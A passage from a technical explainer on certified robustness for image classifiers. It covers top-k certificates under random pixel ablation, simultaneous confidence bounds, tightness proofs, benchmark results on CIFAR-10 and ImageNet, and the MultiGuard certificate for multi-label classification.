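| 4 | 0.182 | 0.218 | 0.432 | 0.262 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.472 | 0.302 | 0.226 |

Label l ranks first only if it stays ahead of the strongest other label. This is guaranteed when one pixel changes (0.351 against 0.299) but not when two do, so the top-1 radius is 1.

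For a top-3 list, the simplest method compares l with its rivals one by one. Two of them may overtake it, so it only has to stay ahead of the third, which starts at 0.08. With three changed pixels, l keeps 0.260 and the third rival reaches at most 0.220. With four, the third rival could reach 0.262, more than l's 0.218, so this method gives a radius of 3. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier top-k certificates for image patches also count the rivals that could individually tie with l and require fewer than k of them.

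At four pixels, however, the attacker can't give the third rival all of Δ and still have votes left for the second. The three limits in the theorem are

- t = 1: 0.08 + 0.182 = 0.262,
- t = 2: (0.08 + 0.15 + 0.182)/2 = 0.206,
- t = 3: (0.08 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.182)/3 = 0.221.

The smallest is 0.206, which is below l's 0.218, so the certificate holds. The water covers the columns at 0.08 and 0.15 but not the one at 0.25. The strongest rival exceeds l without any added share. The other two would need 0.138 and 0.068 to match l, about 0.21 together, and the attacker has only 0.182. At five pixels, l's share falls to 0.178 and the joint limit rises to 0.226, so the certificate fails and the top-3 radius is 4.

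The value of the joint bound increases with the length of the list, because the attacker has to support more rivals. For the same ten labels:

| Labels returned (k) | Δ must stay below (one by one) | Radius | Δ must stay below (joint bound) | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.133 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 3 | 0.190 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.190 | 4 | 0.238 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 4 | 0.270 | 6 |

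The one-by-one method stops improving at k = 4. From there on, the rival l must beat is always one of the six labels with 0.02, and the method does not account for the need for several of them to rise at the same time.

### Keeping the whole list unchanged

The same image has a much smaller guarantee if all three returned labels must stay. The returned set consists of l and the rivals with 0.25 and 0.15. To change it, the attacker only has to replace the weakest member, at 0.15, with the strongest label outside, at 0.08. The set is safe if

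0.15 − Δ > 0.08 + Δ,

which requires Δ below 0.035. A single changed pixel already gives Δ = 0.049, so the radius is zero. At worst, one pixel lowers the third label to 0.101 and raises the fourth to 0.129.

The joint bound doesn't help here, because it relies on the attacker having to raise several rivals at once. The weakest member of a top-k set already has k − 1 labels above it, so raising one more is enough to push it out. In the tank, the columns for those k − 1 labels are at least as high as the weakest member's original share. The certificate can hold only if the water stays below that member's reduced share, so the water covers only the remaining column, and the condition reduces to the gap condition between the labels in places k and k+1.

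Leino and Fredrikson point out that the guarantee for the whole set can also be found by taking the smallest radius of any label in it. In the example, the three radii for staying in the top 3 are 4, 1 and 0, so the set's radius is again 0. The top-1 and top-2 sets each have a radius of 1. Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed requirement is met if the set stays unchanged for one of several list lengths, so the image would be certified for one changed pixel.

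Which of these numbers matters depends on how people use the list. The radius of 4 for the right label is the relevant guarantee if someone looks through the three suggestions for the right one, while the radius of 0 is relevant if a program acts on all three labels.

### The ceiling for a unanimous vote

A longer list raises the ceiling on the certified radius. Suppose every ablated version of the image gets the label l, so p_l = 1 and all rivals start at zero. After the attack l keeps 1 − Δ, and the attacker divides Δ among k rivals. The smallest limit in the theorem is the one for t = k, so the condition is

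1 − Δ > Δ/k, or equivalently Δ < k/(k+1).

For k = 1 this is the familiar limit of one half, and for k = 3 it is three quarters. In changed pixels, the ceilings are:

| Images | Visible pixels | Ceiling for k = 1 | Ceiling for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 45 | 11 pixels | 23 pixels |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 1,000 | 34 pixels | 68 pixels |

On ImageNet, the ceiling doubles from k = 1 to k = 3 because every roughly 34 changed pixels halve the share of ablated inputs that remain untouched. The certificate needs that share to be above one half for k = 1 and above one quarter for k = 3, so the limit is two halvings instead of one. The ceiling rises more slowly for larger k, reaching 88 pixels at k = 5, where the untouched share must be above one sixth. Without the joint bound, the ceiling would stay at 34 for any k, since each rival could receive all of Δ.

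The higher ceiling matters for images on which the vote is already nearly unanimous. Even a unanimous vote would barely raise their top-1 radius, but the existing vote can certify a larger radius for a top-3 list.

### Rounding to whole ablated inputs

The theorem also tightens the probability bounds by rounding them. If the base classifier always gives the same answer for the same ablated input, then p_l is the number of ablated inputs labelled l divided by C(d, s), so every label probability is a multiple of 1/C(d, s). A lower bound on p_l can therefore be rounded up to a multiple of 1/C(d, s), and an upper bound on a rival's probability can be rounded down to one.

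This can change the radius if there are few ablated inputs. A table with ten columns, two of them visible, has 45 ablated inputs, and Δ = 0.2 for one changed column. If sampling shows that l has at least 0.69 of the votes and its strongest rival at most 0.30, the gap of 0.39 is less than the required 0.40. But 0.69 × 45 is 31.05, so l must have at least 32 of the 45 inputs, and 0.30 × 45 is 13.5, so the rival has at most 13. The gap is then at least 19/45, or about 0.42, and the certificate holds.

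With only 45 ablated inputs, sampling is unnecessary because a program can run the base classifier on all of them and compute the exact probabilities. For an image with 1,024 pixels, 50 of them visible, C(d, s) is about 3 × 10⁸⁵, so rounding has no noticeable effect. Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They still need the rounding for their second theorem, which shows how close the certificate is to the best possible one.

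### Why no better proof exists for a single label

A certificate is *tight* if no other proof based on the same information could certify a larger radius. Here that information is the label probabilities and the ablation method. To show tightness for k = 1, Jia and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the given label probabilities and fails when the attacker changes one more feature than the certificate allows.

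In the worked example, the top-1 certificate covers one pixel, so the construction has to fail at two. At r = 2, Δ is 0.095. The classifier assigns the ablated inputs as follows:

| Group | Label l | Strongest rival | All other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-only (0.095) | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared (0.905) | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| Attacked-only (0.095) | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |

On the original image, the clean-only and shared inputs together give l a share of 0.40 and the rival 0.25, as required. On the attacked image, the shared and attacked-only inputs together give l 0.305 and the rival 0.345. The top label has changed, even though a more robust classifier could have the same label probabilities on the original image.

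The construction works in general. Under x, the shared inputs have room for l's remaining votes and all the rival's original votes, because p_l and b₁ sum to at most one. When the certificate fails, p_l − Δ is at most b₁ + Δ, so the rival overtakes or ties with l. If p_l is smaller than Δ, the construction places all of l's votes on clean-only inputs, so l has none after the attack.

Such a classifier is artificial because its designer has to build it around one particular attack, and a trained network is unlikely to behave this way. The tightness result means that proving a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier than its label probabilities, and Jia and colleagues suggest using such information in further research. The result doesn't mean that two changed pixels would fool a real classifier.

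### The extra pixel for longer lists

For k above 1, Jia and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, which they call "almost tight". If their certificate gives a radius of r_l pixels, no certificate based on the same information can give a radius above r_l + 1.

The worst classifier for a top-k list has to distribute the attacked-only inputs so that the weaker rivals all rise to the water level τ. This isn't always possible, because ablated inputs are indivisible and τ, which comes from a division by t, may not correspond to a whole number of them. For example, if two rivals start with no votes and the attacker has seven to give, the level is three and a half, which they can't both reach. Jia and colleagues round down, so a rival may end up just short of τ. If l's remaining share falls between the rival's share and τ, l stays ahead even though the certificate has failed. Changing one more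 pixel removes at least one more ablated input from l, which makes up for the rounding.

Jia and colleagues' certificate for Gaussian noise contains the same minimum over t but does not have this problem. Gaussian noise is continuous, so a set of noisy images can have any probability the proof requires, and the certificate is exactly tight for every k.

For ablation, a small change to the construction removes the undecided pixel. The rivals need to reach only l's remaining share, p_l − Δ, instead of τ. Both p_l (after rounding) and Δ are multiples of 1/C(d, s), so this target always corresponds to a whole number of ablated inputs. When the certificate fails at r_l + 1 pixels, the target is at most τ, so raising the weaker rivals to it takes at most Δ. All k rivals then have at least as many votes as l, so l either loses its place or keeps it only through a tie-break. The proof for k = 1 establishes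 the same outcome, so the certificate is just as tight for longer lists.

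## Estimated probabilities and the price in accuracy

The top-k theorem takes the label probabilities as given, but an image has far too many ablated versions to compute these probabilities exactly. A program therefore estimates them by running the base classifier on a random sample of n versions and counting the votes. If a label gets 40,000 of 100,000 votes, its true probability is probably close to 0.40 but may be slightly lower or higher. To allow for this error, the program uses a lower bound for the protected label l and upper bounds for its rivals. These bounds must all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small error rate such as 0.001.

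### Bounds from a sample of votes

For a single label, Jia and colleagues, in their work on Gaussian noise, use the Clopper–Pearson method. Suppose l gets n_l of the n votes. The lower bound is the value of p at which the chance of getting n_l or more votes is exactly α. If the true probability were any smaller, the observed count would be even less likely. As a formula,

lower bound for l = B(α; n_l, n − n_l + 1),

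where B(α; u, v) is the α-quantile of the beta distribution with shape parameters u and v. For a rival with n_j votes, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n_j or fewer votes is α, which is B(1 − α; n_j + 1, n − n_j). Both bounds come from exact binomial probabilities and not from a bell-curve approximation, so they also hold for labels with few votes or none.

If each bound could fail with probability α, the chance that at least one of ten labels' bounds fails could be as high as 10α. Jia and colleagues' procedure, SimuEM, therefore gives each of the c labels an error rate of α/c (the *Bonferroni correction*). The chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total error rate is at most α, even though the counts depend on each other. The theorem uses only the k strongest rivals, but the program selects them using the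 same votes, so the bounds have to hold for all labels.

Splitting the allowed error rate across ImageNet's 1,000 labels lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a million per label. The intervals become only about 54% wider, because large deviations are very rare in a large sample.

Jia and colleagues considered two older methods for simultaneous intervals and rejected both. Goodman's method requires an expected count of at least five for every label, and many ImageNet labels get almost no votes. Sison and Glaz's method is only approximate, so its true confidence level may be slightly below 1 − α.

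SimuEM's c bounds are for one label l chosen in advance, such as the true label of a test image. An operator who wants guarantees for whichever labels rank highest needs a lower and an upper bound for every label, so each of the 2c bounds has an error rate of α/(2c).

The last step caps the rivals' total probability. Each upper bound is a little too high, and the excess accumulates when several are added. Since all label probabilities sum to at most one, the rivals' total cannot exceed one minus l's lower bound, or 1 − p_l. In the theorem, the program therefore replaces b₁ + … + b_t with the smaller of that sum and 1 − p_l.

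### A worked count

Suppose the program collects n = 100,000 votes for the invented image from the previous section, with ten labels and α = 0.001. Each bound then has an error rate of 0.0001.

| Label | Votes | Bound on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| l | 40,000 | at least 0.394 |
| Strongest rival | 25,000 | at most 0.255 |
| Second rival | 15,000 | at most 0.154 |
| Third rival | 8,000 | at most 0.083 |
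| Each of the other six | 2,000 | at most 0.022 |

With exact probabilities, the top-3 radius was four pixels. At r = 4, Δ is 0.182, so with estimated probabilities the lower bound on l's probability is 0.213. The joint limit for the three rivals is (0.083 + 0.154 + 0.182)/2, or 0.210. This is slightly below 0.213, so the certificate still holds at four pixels.

For the same vote shares, 100,000 votes give a certified radius of 4 pixels, 10,000 votes a radius of 3, and 1,000 votes a radius of 2. More than 100,000 votes would not increase the radius, since even the exact probabilities don't certify a fifth pixel.

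The simpler alternative to SimuEM, which Jia and colleagues call BinoCP, computes only the lower bound for l, at the full error rate α, and uses one minus that bound as the upper bound for every rival. In the example, l has a probability of at least 0.395, so each rival could have up to 0.605. BinoCP therefore cannot certify a single answer, because a rival might be ahead of l before any attack, whereas SimuEM certifies one pixel for the same votes. For a top-3 list, BinoCP certifies a radius of 3, but only because the cap limits the three rivals to 0.605 between them; without it, each could have 0.605 and there would be no certificate.

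BinoCP can be the better choice when l has nearly all the votes, because one minus l's lower bound is then already a good upper bound for any rival, and BinoCP does not have to split α. Jia and colleagues found this pattern with Gaussian noise on images, where SimuEM certified more images at small radii and BinoCP certified more at large ones.

The certificate applies to the list that the smoothed classifier would return if the label probabilities were known exactly. In practice, this list must also be estimated. Jia and colleagues' procedure compares each label in the top k with the next one down and returns no answer if any gap could be due to chance. For example, at α = 0.001, two neighbouring labels with about 8,000 votes each must differ by roughly 420 votes. When the procedure does return a set, the set is wrong with probability at most α. The procedure is stricter than necessary for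 a set, because it also returns no answer when only the order of the first two labels is in doubt.

### The Gaussian certificate converted to pixels

Jia and colleagues' earlier top-k certificate for Gaussian noise made a natural baseline for ablation. Its random versions of an image have independent noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If an attack moves the image by an ℓ2 distance R, a label with probability p keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), and a group of labels with total probability p reaches at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). The certified radius is the R at which l's smallest share equals its rivals' joint limit:

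Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(b₁ + … + b_t) + R/σ) / t.

This is the ablation condition with a different formula for the change in probability. Ablation always subtracts or adds Δ, whereas the change under Gaussian noise depends on the starting probability. For k = 1, the solution is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(b₁)). For larger k, there is no closed-form solution, so a program solves the equation for each t by binary search and takes the largest of the k results.

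The certificate works well against the ℓ2 attacks it is designed for. With σ = 0.5 and attacks of ℓ2 norm below 0.5, Jia and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five.

Comparing an ℓ2 guarantee with ablation requires converting distances to pixels. Colour values lie between 0 and 1, so rewriting a pixel changes each of its three values by at most 1 and adds at most 3 to the squared distance. Rewriting r pixels therefore gives a distance of at most √(3r), and an ℓ2 radius R covers r pixels if r is below R²/3. The published results rule out R/√3, which is an easy misreading of this limit. At σ = 1, the largest noise level in the comparison, a unanimous vote of 100,000 gives a top-1 radius of about 3.8, which covers four pixels under the correct rule but would cover only two under the misreading. On ImageNet,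 top-1 accuracy is 8.8% at four pixels and zero at five.

The conversion is valid but wasteful. The Gaussian method does well at a radius of 0.5, but covering changes to one pixel requires a radius of 1.73, and covering five pixels requires 3.87. A radius of 3.87 also includes shifting every colour value of an ImageNet picture by 0.01, so the Gaussian guarantee has to rule out that attack and many others that a sparse attacker cannot carry out.

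### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Jia and colleagues tested top-k ablation on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ResNet-110 as the base classifier for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used n = 100,000 votes per image and α = 0.001, with s = 50 visible pixels on CIFAR-10 and s = 1,000 on ImageNet. For Gaussian noise and random replacement, they tried five noise levels and reported the best result for each number of changed pixels, whereas for ablation they used a single s per dataset. The tables give certified accuracy in per cent.

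**ImageNet**

| Method | 1 pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1, Gaussian noise | 22.6 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Top 1, random replacement | 33.8 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Top 1, ablation with one bound | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| Top 1, ablation with SimuEM | 63.4 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
| Top 3, Gaussian noise | 32.6 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Top 3, ablation with SimuEM | 74.0 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 69.2 |

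**CIFAR-10**

| Method | 1 pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1, Gaussian noise | 11.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 1, random replacement | 18.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Top 1, ablation with one bound | 70.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 61.0 |
| Top 1, ablation with SimuEM | 74.6 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 3, Gaussian noise | 24.4 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Top 3, ablation with SimuEM | 88.6 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 78.0 |

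With five pixels changed, ablation certifies the true label in the top three for 69.2% of the ImageNet images, compared with 9.0% for converted Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 78.0% and 0.4%, and both gaps are too large for any plausible tuning to close.

The ablation figures fall more slowly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because each ablated ImageNet picture shows 2% of its pixels, compared with 4.9% on CIFAR-10. If five pixels are changed, at least one of them appears in about 10% of the ablated versions of an ImageNet picture and in 22% of those of a CIFAR-10 picture. Five pixels are also a much smaller part of an ImageNet picture, about one pixel in 10,000.

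Each certificate may be false with probability up to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates among 500 images is at most 0.5. Jia and colleagues' work on Gaussian noise includes a formula that corrects for this, and it applies equally to ablation. For the same 500 images, it turns a certified accuracy of 69.2% into at least 68.2%, with 99.9% confidence. The small test set adds more uncertainty, since the usual 95% margin of error for ImageNet as a whole is about four percentage points either way.

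Jia and colleagues also compared their top-1 results on CIFAR-10 with those of a verification method by Chiang and colleagues, which certified 40.0% of images at one pixel and 30.8% at five. That method's guarantees are certain, while those from ablation hold with 99.9% confidence.

Ablation also works on three-dimensional objects, such as those in the ModelNet40 collection, which the base classifier PointNet receives as clouds of points. With 16 visible points and 10,000 votes, Jia and colleagues certified 77.9% of objects for the top label and 90.1% for the top three when an attacker modifies 10 points. At 50 modified points, the figures were 57.0% and 77.5%. The longer list thus helped more against the larger attack. On ImageNet, however, the top-3 advantage shrinks from 10.6 percentage points at one modified pixel to 8.4 at five.

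### Where the top-1 improvement comes from

Hammoudeh and Lowd later gave Jia and colleagues' analysis more credit for top-1 results than Jia and colleagues did. They write that this "novel certification analysis" improved ablation's guarantees, and in their tests the best median radius on CIFAR-10 rises from 7 pixels with the original method to 10 with the improved one. But Jia and colleagues report that their sharper top-1 radius made a negligible difference. In both of their tables, Levine and Feizi's method with SimuEM added has exactly the same accuracies as Jia and colleagues' method.

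The two findings are compatible because the improved method changes both the theorem and the intervals. For k = 1, the new theorem adds only the rounding to whole ablated inputs, which is irrelevant for images. The gain comes from SimuEM's intervals, which bound the runner-up's probability directly and so let the program use the gap condition, whereas Levine and Feizi's experiments relied on the majority condition. Levine and Feizi had warned that simultaneous bounds over many classes could add estimation error, but SimuEM raised certified accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points.

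How much the intervals help depends on s. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the original and improved versions on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with α = 0.0001. The table shows the improved version's accuracies, which are up to 1.4 points lower than the original's.

| Visible pixels (s) | Accuracy without attack | Median radius, original | Median radius, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 84.1% | 4 | 4 |
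| 100 | 80.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 75 | 78.1% | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 72.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 25 | 68.1% | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 64.7% | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 51.8% | 0 | 3 |

At s = 75, a radius of 7 under the majority condition requires 91% of the votes. The runner-up then has at most 9%, so it hardly matters whether the program measures its share or assumes the worst case. At s = 15, the votes are more scattered. If the right label has 55% and the runner-up 27%, the majority condition certifies three pixels, because a fourth could bring the right label below one half. The gap condition certifies ten, which matches the difference between the medians in the table.

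Jia and colleagues' comparison used s = 50, where the intervals matter only moderately. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose the best s for each version, and better intervals also shift that choice towards fewer visible pixels. The theorem is new for longer lists, but none of Jia and colleagues' experiments measures how much top-3 accuracy would be lost if the program compared l with its rivals one by one instead of using the joint bound.

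### Choosing s, k, n and α

The number of visible pixels has the largest effect on accuracy. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's table, raising the median radius from 7 to 10 lowers accuracy without an attack by 13 percentage points. Less extreme settings also reduce accuracy substantially, even when nobody attacks. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.3% for Levine and Feizi's smoothed version with 75 visible pixels. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.2% and their smoothed version 61.0%.

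The same trade-off applies to longer lists. Jia and colleagues found that a larger s raises top-3 accuracy without an attack, but that certified accuracy then falls to zero at fewer changed pixels. The formula for a unanimous vote limits top-3 certificates on CIFAR-10 to 27 pixels with s = 50 and 13 with s = 100.

Raising k recovers some of the lost accuracy. At five changed pixels, going from one label to three adds 14.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on ImageNet. With one changed pixel, the certified top-3 accuracy on ImageNet is 74.0%, close to what the ordinary ResNet-50 achieves with a single label and no attack. But the prediction becomes less specific as k grows. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so three labels chosen at random would include the right one 30% of the time, compared with 0.3% on ImageNet. The smaller gain on ImageNet is therefore more impressive. Changing k requires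 no retraining and no new votes, since the certificates for every k can be computed from the same counts.

More votes tighten the bounds slowly. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the base classifier. At n = 100,000, certifying 500 images takes 50 million runs. Extra votes help most with images close to a threshold, like the worked example at four pixels, but they cannot compensate for a base classifier whose votes are too scattered.

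The error rate α has the least effect on certified accuracy. In the worked example, making it a hundred times smaller would widen the intervals by only about 28%, and Jia and colleagues found negligible differences between confidence levels once α was small. There is little reason, then, to accept a high error rate. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the maximum chance of certifying an image that should not be certified from one in twenty to one in a thousand.

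### Newer work on sparse changes

No results from 2025 or 2026 appear to cover top-k lists under random ablation, so Jia and colleagues' figures remain the reference. Recent research on sparse changes has concentrated on verifying ordinary networks without a vote. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's "top-t" method, where t is the number of changed pixels rather than the length of a list, computes tighter limits on a network's outputs under a sparse attack. On its own, it could not verify any image outside MNIST when the attacker may choose which pixel to change, but it considerably improves CoVerD, an existing verifier that divides the problem into smaller sets of pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) also splits the possible attacks into smaller groups and verifies substantially more cases than earlier programs.

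## MultiGuard and the guaranteed number of correct labels

In 2022, Jia and colleagues published MultiGuard, the first certificate for multi-label classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise to the whole image and assumes a limit R on the ℓ2 size of an attack, not on the number of changed features. The detailed results are for R = 0.5, but rewriting a single pixel can move an image by 1.73, so they don't guarantee robustness to arbitrary changes in even one pixel. However, MultiGuard's way of counting true labels does not depend on the kind of noise, and ablation allows the same guarantee.

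As defined earlier, the guarantee is that at least q of the true labels L(x) stay among the k returned labels, however the attacker changes the input within distance R.

### Several labels per vote

The base classifier names k′ labels for each noisy copy of the image, so the label probabilities add up to k′ instead of one.

The number k′ sets how many labels each vote contains, while k only sets how many labels the user receives at the end. If k′ = 1 and a lighthouse dominates the photograph, nearly every vote may go to "lighthouse", and "sea" and "rock" may get too few votes to stand out from wrong labels. With k′ = 3, all three can appear in almost every vote.

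### How an attack removes true labels

Let m be the number of true labels. If fewer than q of them are on the list after an attack, false labels fill at least k − q + 1 of its k places, and at least m − q + 1 true labels are missing. Every label on the list has at least as many votes as every missing label, so the true label with the q-th most votes among true labels has no more votes than the false label ranked (k − q + 1)-th among false labels. Proving that this cannot happen guarantees that at least q true labels are on the list after the attack.

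The attacker does best by pushing the least probable true labels out of the prediction and the most probable false labels into it. Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … be the probabilities of the m − q + 1 least probable true labels, and let b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … be those of the k − q + 1 most probable false labels. The certificate needs two bounds that hold after the attack: a lower bound on the largest probability in the first group and an upper bound on the smallest probability in the second.

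For a single label with probability p, the limits are the same as in the top-k certificate for Gaussian noise:

lo(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and hi(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

The *single-label terms* of the certificate are lo(a₁) and hi(b₁).

The *joint terms* limit several labels at once. Suppose we pick one of the k′ named labels at random for each noisy copy. This gives an ordinary single-label classifier, in which a group of labels with total probability P has probability P/k′. After the attack, the group's probability under this classifier is at least lo(P/k′), so its total probability under the original classifier is at least k′ · lo(P/k′). If the group has u labels, the most probable one has at least the average probability, (k′/u) · lo(P/k′). By the same reasoning, if v false labels have total probability P before the attack, the least probable one afterward has probability at most (k′/v)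 · hi(P/k′).

These bounds can be proved with the standard Neyman–Pearson lemma by using the random pick, because the lemma also holds for classifiers that make random choices. Jia and colleagues instead prove them with a new version of the lemma for several functions at once, and write that the standard lemma is insufficient because it covers only one function.

The full condition is that q true labels stay if

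max{ lo(a₁), max over u of (k′/u) · lo((a₁ + … + a_u)/k′) }
\> min{ hi(b₁), min over v of (k′/v) · hi((b₁ + … + b_v)/k′) },

where u runs from 1 to m − q + 1 and v from 1 to k − q + 1. The guaranteed overlap is the largest q that satisfies the condition, or zero if none does.

Two earlier results are special cases. With one true label and k′ = k = 1, the condition reduces to lo(p) > hi(b₁), which is Cohen and colleagues' certificate for a single answer. With one true label, k′ = 1 and any k, it becomes Jia and colleagues' top-k certificate for Gaussian noise. Unlike that certificate, MultiGuard has no proof that its radius is the best possible.

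### Why two labels are harder to expel than one

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attack shifts the cloud in one direction. Copies on the side it moves away from become much less likely, and those on the other side become more likely. The label "lighthouse" loses the most votes if they all come from the copies that the shift makes rarest. If each copy has only one vote, the votes for "sea" must come from other copies, where the attack does less damage, so no attack can be as bad as possible for both labels.

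If each copy has two votes, it can name both lighthouse and sea, and both labels can lose the same copies. In general, up to k′ labels can share the worst copies. A joint term therefore improves on the single-label term only if it covers more than k′ labels. (This follows from the shape of the two functions: lo is convex, hi is concave, and both are zero at zero.)

### A worked example

Suppose the base classifier names one label per noisy copy of a photograph, with these probabilities:

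- true labels: lighthouse 0.35, sea 0.25, rock 0.20
- false labels: boat 0.10, castle 0.06, pier 0.04

The smoothed classifier returns three labels, the noise level is σ = 0.5, and the attacker can change the image by R = 0.4. To remove all true labels from the output, the attacker has to make boat, castle and pier rank above the other three labels.

Considered individually, the lighthouse could fall from 0.35 to 0.118 and the pier could rise from 0.04 to 0.171, so the single-label terms do not rule out the attack. But the three true labels together can only fall from 0.80 to 0.517, so the strongest of them keeps at least 0.172. Castle and pier together can only rise from 0.10 to 0.315, so the weaker of the two reaches at most 0.158. Because this is below 0.172, at least one true label stays in the predicted set.

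The table gives the largest R for each overlap. The first method applies the earlier top-k certificate to each true label separately and counts the labels it certifies.

| True labels guaranteed (q) | Label by label | MultiGuard, single-label terms only | MultiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The label-by-label method does worst partly because it assumes the other true labels can displace the one it is checking. When it checks the lighthouse, it counts sea and rock as two of the three labels needed to push it out, so the attacker has to raise only the boat's score. For q = 3, all methods give the same result, because replacing the rock with one false label is enough to break the guarantee.

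### Certified precision, recall and F1

For each image, certified precision is q/k and certified recall is q/m, as before. Jia and colleagues also report certified F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2q/(m + k). They average all three over the test images. If an image has one true label and the classifier returns three labels, certifying the true label gives an F1 of 50%.

Jacob and colleagues define certified precision and certified recall differently from MultiGuard, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. Their classifier has no fixed list length, so they compute precision by dividing by the number of true labels that are certain to stay plus the number of false labels that an attack might add. They also pool the counts of all images before dividing. Suppose one image keeps its only true label and another may lose all nine of its true labels. The average of the two recalls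 is 50%, but the pooled recall is 10%.

### Results on VOC 2007

VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. Jia and colleagues certified 500 random test images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each. They set the error rate α to 0.001, σ to 0.5, k′ to 1 and k to 3.

MultiGuard trained its base classifier with an *asymmetric loss*, which is designed for images where most labels are absent. On such images, absent labels would account for most of an ordinary loss. The asymmetric loss gives an absent label no weight when the classifier assigns it a probability below 5%, and little weight when the probability is slightly higher. MultiGuard also added noise to the training images, which substantially improved the certified results.

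At R = 0.5, the results in per cent are:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label by label | 24.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| MultiGuard, single-label terms only | 23.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiGuard | 31.3 | 66.4 | 42.6 |

With three predicted labels per image, a precision of 31.3% means that an average of 0.94 true labels per image are guaranteed. Together with a recall of 66.4%, this suggests that a typical image has only one or two true labels. The collection's average of 2.5 objects per image is higher, but it seems to count two cars as two objects. If images have about 1.5 true labels on average, precision could not exceed roughly 50% even without an attack, so recall is more informative.

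Without the joint terms, MultiGuard does slightly worse than the label-by-label method, which is the opposite of the result in the worked example. The label-by-label method still uses a joint bound on the rivals, which helps when there are few votes. With 1,000 votes, a label that never receives one could still have a probability of about 1%, and on VOC there may be well over a dozen such labels. MultiGuard caps the total probability for any group of false labels at k′ minus the lower bounds of all the true labels, but only the joint terms can use this cap.

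The joint treatment of true labels can explain only part of MultiGuard's advantage over label-by-label certification, although Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage to it. MultiGuard guarantees 0.21 more labels per image on average. If all of these were on images with two or more true labels, each would raise that image's recall by at most 50 percentage points, and average recall would rise by at most 10.5 points, but it rose by 14.8. Some of the gain must therefore come from images with one true label, for which the two certificates are identical if they use the same probability bounds. The baseline probably used looser bounds. Comparing MultiGuard with and without the joint terms is a cleaner test of the method, and including them adds 7.7 points of precision and 17.6 points of recall. This comparison removes the terms for true and false labels together, so it doesn't show how much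 each contributes.

### MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE

The other two collections have about four times as many classes as VOC. MS-COCO has 80, and NUS-WIDE, which consists of photographs from Flickr, has 81. Jia and colleagues used k′ = 3 and k = 10 for both and certified 500 images from each. They report that MultiGuard again did better than label-by-label certification, but they show the results as curves without giving the numbers.

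These settings limit the precision and how much the joint terms can help. Images have 2.9 true labels on average in MS-COCO and 2.4 in NUS-WIDE, so with ten returned labels, the average precision cannot exceed about 29% and 24%, respectively. With k′ = 3, the joint term for true labels can help only on images with at least four true labels. Any improvement from the joint terms on these datasets must therefore come mainly from the term for false labels, where the attacker has to raise as many as ten labels.

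### The effects of k′, k and the noise level

Jia and colleagues found the same patterns on all three collections.

Increasing k′, the number of labels per vote, raises precision, recall and F1 without an attack, but all three then fall faster as R grows. More true labels receive votes, but more labels can also share the copies that an attack affects most, which weakens the joint terms. The best k′ therefore depends on how large an attack the operator expects.

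Returning more labels (a larger k) lowers precision without an attack, because the additional labels are mostly wrong. But precision falls more slowly as R grows, because the attacker has to raise more false labels above the true ones. Recall rises with k at every R. F1, which combines precision and recall, shows the same trade-off as precision.

For the same votes, the limits depend only on R/σ, so doubling the noise level σ doubles the certified radius. In practice, more noise makes the votes worse because the base classifier has to recognise objects in noisier images. Among the three levels tested (0.25, 0.5 and 1), higher noise gave worse results without an attack but better results at large R.

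The number of votes and the error rate matter less, as with the top-k certificates.

### A misprint in the upper bound

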